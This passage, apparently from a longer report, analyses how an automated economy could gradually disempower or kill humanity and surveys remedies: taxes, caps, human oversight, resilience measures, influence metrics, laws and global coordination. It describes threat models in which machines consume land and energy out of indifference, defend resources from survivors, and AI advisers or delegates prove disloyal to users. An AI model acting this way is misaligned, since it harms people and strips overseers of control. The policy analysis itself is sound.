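After a war or a climate disaster, survivors would at least have the planet to themselves. If each person needed a fifth of a hectare, ten million people could live on about a thousandth of the world's present cropland, so they could farm only the best of it. They could salvage steel from empty cities. Their small numbers would also limit any further damage they did.

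None of this would be true if automated companies had depleted what people live on and were still operating. The pressure would not ease as people died, and could keep growing, because the companies would no longer be producing for them. If machines used 1% of cropland and doubled their use every ten years, they would use all of it after about 66 years, taking the second half in the last ten. Refuges that had looked safe for half a century could disappear within a decade. Pollution or heat from the machines could reach people even sooner, in places where nobody had built anything.

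This makes automation the most direct answer to the adaptation objection, because it supplies the link that the environmental scenarios lack. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a similar danger from a single highly capable AI system, which might alter the Earth's environment on a large scale and kill everyone out of indifference to human survival. A machine economy could have the same effect without one system in charge. Its hold on land and energy would also block recovery. Survivors with only a few waterwheels for power could not outbid it for copper deposits or sunny land, and they could not take them by force if it defended its property.

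Critch and others can explain how an automated economy might kill everyone, but they cannot point to one that exists. Scientists studying climate, by contrast, have measured the bleaching of coral reefs but cannot show how it would lead to extinction. Survivors would also need little land, which is a reason for hope. A rich machine economy could leave them a thousandth of the cropland and lose almost nothing, so anyone who still controlled part of that economy, and cared even slightly about people, could keep millions alive. Those people might still be permanently disempowered.

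A machine economy might also break down, for instance if it could no longer make its most advanced computer chips. Anyone still alive would then be in the same position as survivors of an ordinary collapse. They might have poorer soil and a hotter climate, but also billions of abandoned solar panels, some of which would keep producing electricity for decades.

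## Ways to interrupt the accumulation

The argument depends on all five of its steps, so people could prevent the catastrophe by making any one of them fail. Most proposals concern the third step, in which people carry on although they would all prefer to survive. Others would stop small harms from adding up, or keep the damage reversible. None is close to complete. Kulveit and colleagues say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

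### Changing the actors or the pressure on them

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes two ways to interrupt the third step. People could change the actors, so that every company, government and AI system strongly opposes pushing humans aside. Or they could ease the competition, so that an actor with ordinary motives can hold back without being outcompeted. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary.

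Changing the actors works only if it succeeds with almost all of them. If each of a hundred companies had an independent 99% chance of reliably protecting people, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would fail to. That company could take business from the other 99, which would then have to copy it or shrink.

Easing the competition avoids this problem, but Critch says more work is needed to define a "tolerable level" of competitive pressure in each industry. One definition could be based on how long careless companies take to gain half the market. In the earlier example, they took about 24 years, growing 15% a year while careful companies grew 5%. If a tax or a shared standard cut their growth to 6%, they would take about 230 years. Regulators may therefore only have to remove enough of the advantage to leave time for a better solution.

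One commenter thought that Critch overestimated the pressure, because big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel against automation. If so, directors have more freedom than they do in his stories, and changing their minds would achieve more.

Competition can also protect people. Critch endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for private regulators to compete at finding good ways to control AI, while governments set the goals. The rules might then improve as fast as the technology. But if AI companies could choose and pay their own regulators, the regulators might compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest when they gave top ratings to investments backed by bad loans before the 2008 financial crisis.

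Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct limits. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Each one means giving up something valuable, and the more it requires giving up, the more companies gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt the limits, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

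They also want to strengthen people's influence, with faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand without help, and AI "delegates" that argue for individuals. In the invented country, a delegate could lobby for someone living on a grant as quickly as a company's lobbyist does. But the delegate might not be loyal to its user, a worry Kulveit has about AI advisers. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that a direct democracy could be more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture.

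### Industries that serve human bodies

Critch argued that healthcare, farming, education and entertainment serve humans rather than machines, so if these industries stay rich, they will have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. He described the aim as "regulatory capture" on behalf of humanity, borrowing the term for an industry gaining control of its regulator. When he published his 2024 forecast, he was himself running a healthcare company that used AI to collect patients' medical records, research their questions and prepare them for appointments.

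This would restore some of the protection that people had when companies needed them. Small industries can have a lot of political power. For example, farming produces less than 2% of the European Union's economic output, but nearly a third of the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027 goes to agricultural policy.

Readers of the forecast objected that machine industries would outcompete the human ones. One expected companies run by AI to leave no resources for hospitals, even if hospitals never automated. Another wrote that machines can expand so quickly that anything specific to humans soon becomes tiny in comparison. Healthcare, for example, is about 18% of the American economy. If it stayed the same size while everything else grew by 10% a year, its share would fall to about 1% after thirty years and 0.2% after fifty.

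A third reader asked how people could keep control of regulation without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that to avoid extinction, humans must keep some power almost by definition. His proposal is therefore a way for people to keep power they already have, and it would work best if adopted early. Someone would also have to pay for patients' care. If patients had no income, the government would have to pay, and hospitals would depend on the same state that no longer needed its citizens.

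Another commenter suggested reserving certain tasks by law for qualified people, as many countries already do in medicine and auditing. This would keep a human formally in charge even if machines did most of the thinking. It would also slow growth, and a doctor who signed whatever the software recommended would have little real control.

### Pricing or capping small harms

A price or a cap would interrupt the second step, in which each harm is too small to deter anyone. In the thousand-actor example, each act does the group about 100 units of harm. If a government charged that much per act, only people who gained more than 100 units would go ahead. A government could instead set a cap by selling a fixed number of permits. The European Union has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005, and by 2024 those emissions had roughly halved, although subsidies for renewable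 energy and other policies also helped.

A yearly cap can make the total risk look smaller than it is. Suppose the government allows only a hundred of the thousand acts each year. The risk in any one year falls from about 9.5% to 1%. But after fifty years, people have carried out 5,000 acts, and the chance that a catastrophe has happened is about 39%. To keep the total risk below 5%, the government could allow only about 500 acts ever. A yearly cap is enough only if the harm clears, as it does in the lake that breaks down 100 kilograms of pollutant a year.

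In the United States, the Clean Water Act of 1972 takes roughly this approach to polluted lakes. States calculate how much of a pollutant a lake can absorb and divide that amount among the sources. But the Act generally requires permits for discharges from pipes but not for rain running off fields, so a state could set the right limit for the lake with sixty farms and still be unable to enforce it under federal law.

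Lost influence is harder to price than pollution because it has no unit of measurement like the tonne. A tax on AI revenue would be a crude substitute because it would tax software that finds new medicines at the same rate as software that lobbies ministers.

### Staying able to recover

The fourth step fails if people can still undo the damage when they notice it, and the fifth fails if the survivors can rebuild. Liu and colleagues argue that people can adapt before a disaster by reducing their vulnerability while they try to prevent the hazard. The gaps they list include alternative foods for a volcanic winter and refuges where some people could survive a global catastrophe. The main advantage of such measures is that one precaution can help against several dangers. A grain reserve, for example, feeds people after a crop disease, a war or an eruption.

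Liu and colleagues also warn against merely "symbolic" safety, where politicians may adopt a simple technical fix and avoid harder changes. In the crop-disease example, a treatment that halved the chance of an outbreak would achieve nothing if the government then sold enough grain to double the chance that an outbreak led to collapse. A remedy can also create a new weakness, as stratospheric aerosol injection does in Kemp's scenario.

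People can make decisions easier to reverse by preserving old skills and materials. The US Naval Academy dropped training in navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the training back in 2015, while there were still people who could teach it, partly because enemies could jam the satellites. That same year, agricultural researchers who had lost access to their seed collection in Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew duplicates from the seed vault on Svalbard, in the Arctic. They grew plants from the duplicates and later returned fresh seeds to the vault.

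A ministry that relied on AI could do something similar by running its offices without the software for a few days each year. Parliament could also make any law that handed decisions to machines expire unless members renewed it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it permanently. A ministry that delegated nearly everything would leave people with little influence now, but the chance of permanent loss could still be low if its staff were able to take the work back.

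Competition threatens these precautions too, because they cost money every year and look wasteful until someone needs them. Expiry dates can also become a formality. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and he and his successors have renewed it more than twenty times.

### Measuring human influence

People can only act in time if somebody is measuring the right thing. Besides the economic measures described earlier, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much popular content people still create, how many people form close relationships with AI systems, and how well AI can persuade people or invent ideologies. In politics, they suggest measuring how complex laws have become, as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them, and how much AI systems contribute to policy, policing and lobbying. These measures can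 mislead. For example, tax law was hard to understand long before anyone used AI to write it.

A more direct test is whether governments do what people want. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy with opinion surveys on 1,779 questions and concluded that average citizens had little independent influence. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often. Both sides used much the same data, so people would probably dispute even a well-measured decline in influence.

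*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human influence from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The paper presents this scale as shorthand and does not specify how influence is divided among people or which decisions they can still contest. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has some influence, or that half the population has all of it.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a precise index for one person who relies on an AI adviser. It can be written as

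disempowerment = value achievable alone at the start − expected value with the adviser,

where the person's original goals determine the value of both outcomes. Suppose someone could have achieved 100 units alone and gets 130 with the adviser. The index is −30, so the adviser has made them better off. But after ten years of relying on it, they might manage only 60 alone. The index could stay at −30, because the adviser's help would hide the loss. The paper treats the help and the loss as separate terms, and anyone using the index to watch for danger should report both. It doesn't cover advisers that change what the person wants.

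Repeated measurements would help people notice gradual changes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests them for armed forces, where officers might otherwise lose authority too slowly for anyone to notice. But if citizens' success rate in getting laws passed fell by half a percentage point a year, and each yearly estimate could be off by three points either way, researchers would need seven to nine years to be confident that the rate was falling.

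Governments might not respond even then. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments repeatedly rush to rescue collapsing industries while people's economic role slowly shrinks. To avoid this, a legislature could decide in advance how it would respond, such as by raising the tax on AI revenue, if an indicator crossed a certain level.

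### Laws about single models and sudden events

Most of the new rules for advanced AI focus on individual models or incidents. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on the most capable models, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident".

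Neither law suits the invented country well, because thousands of companies there replaced their staff with software that worked as intended, so there was no incident to report. The European law mentions harm to "society as a whole", so regulators could interpret it broadly, but each developer is responsible for its own model. If ten developers each supplied a tenth of the software, any one of them could truthfully say that withdrawing its model would have changed very little.

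Other government action comes closer to the remedies above, but it is patchy.

| Remedy | Action in force or proposed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Making developers more careful | The AI Act and the California law | Companies that use safe models to replace people |
| Reducing the reward for low standards | The EU's carbon charge on imports, which began to apply fully in January 2026 | Everything except a few goods such as steel and cement |
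| Capping small harms | The EU's emissions market | Most of the world's emissions |
| Keeping people in charge | The AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, which the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay | The combined effect of many systems |
| Measuring the change | A US Senate bill from November 2025 that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI | Influence over government and culture |

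Lawmakers can write rules about accumulated harm. American environmental regulations from 1978 required federal agencies to consider "individually minor but collectively significant actions" before approving a project. The agencies had to study the combined effect but not prevent it, and the White House withdrew the regulations in 2025.

Rules for individual models could still be useful, because many companies rely on software from a few developers. Governments often collect fuel tax from distributors rather than from the drivers who burn the fuel. In the same way, governments could collect a tax or usage figures from AI developers without claiming that any one developer had caused the whole problem.

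In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they argue for many kinds of defence, with alignment as only one. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. They also think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out some of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

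Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience suits harms that no single model causes. Their ideas about reform are harder to assess, because some obstacles to change also protect people. They point out that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and ask how to make testing faster. Faster testing could save many lives, but if regulators achieved it by having AI systems check the work of other AI systems, people would have one fewer place to intervene. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and object only to preserving the status quo for its own sake. A regulator could follow their advice and still insist that people be able to stop a trial or reject a drug.

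### The dispute over central coordination

A worldwide cap needs somebody to set it and to punish countries that cheat. The main dispute over remedies is whether to give a central authority that much power.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes Bostrom's suggestion that a civilisation facing very dangerous technologies might need constant surveillance, preventive policing and effective global governance. Such governance could mean a world government, a dominant state or very robust cooperation between states. In his most extreme example, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. The dangers he lists include small damages that add up. For these, the case for global governance is strong, because a few large countries that refuse to cooperate can undo everyone else's restraint.

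One commenter on Critch's forecast said that to keep AI development halted as powerful systems became cheaper to build, governments would have to control large data centres, then small ones, and eventually confiscate some personal computers and inspect one another's secret military sites. The commenter considered this a reason not to try, but someone who thought the danger great enough could see it as an argument for a much stronger authority.

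Cremer and Kemp think such powers could be as dangerous as the threats they are meant to prevent. Governments have often used emergencies to gain powers they then kept, and if the emergency is human extinction, almost any measure can seem justified. They also say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had used more emergency powers, after allowing for the disasters' size and severity. That doesn't prove the powers caused the deaths, because a badly prepared government might both use more emergency powers and lose more people.

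Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which could catch someone engineering a pandemic but could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. If such a government ruled the whole world and nobody could ever remove it, that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

A world government could also fail without being oppressive, and its mistakes would affect everyone at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity has no single seat of authority and that its resilience has historically depended on having many parts that fail for different reasons.

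Suppose that ten blocs each have an independent 10% chance of adopting a ruinous policy, and that a world government would have the same 10% chance. If one bloc's mistake is enough to ruin everyone, the chance of ruin is about 65%, so a world government would be much safer. If ruin takes six blocs, the chance falls to about 0.015%, and a world government would be far more dangerous. Accumulated harms usually need many contributors, which favours separate blocs. But competition can push all the blocs in the same direction, and if it had a 30% chance of making all ten adopt the ruinous policy, a world government would again be safer.

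The most oppressive of Bostrom's measures are the least useful against ordinary decisions. A government can find out that a power station burns gas or that a bank has replaced its clerks without using hidden microphones. An authority that dealt only with accumulated harms could rely on public accounts, inspections and penalties, as countries did when they protected the ozone layer. A complete ban on AI research would be harder to enforce, because people could do the work in secret.

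Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies through democratic decisions. They argue that groups whose members think differently make fewer mistakes, and that voters are unlikely to tolerate risks that could kill them. They cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war as evidence that countries can restrain a technology. That treaty is a fairly easy example because countries gave up nothing that ordinary businesses depended on. Voters have also accepted many slow harms, including decades of rising emissions.

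Assemblies of randomly chosen citizens might do better, because their members have time to study a problem. But somebody still has to act on their advice. In 2020 a French assembly of 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate change. Its members later graded the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

Countries could instead create an authority with one narrow task, an expiry date and members that were free to leave. It would be much harder to turn into a permanent tyranny than a world government. It would also be weaker, because members that could leave easily might do so as soon as restraint became burdensome. Trade restrictions on countries outside the agreement would make leaving more costly, but only if the remaining members together had a large enough economy for the restrictions to hurt.
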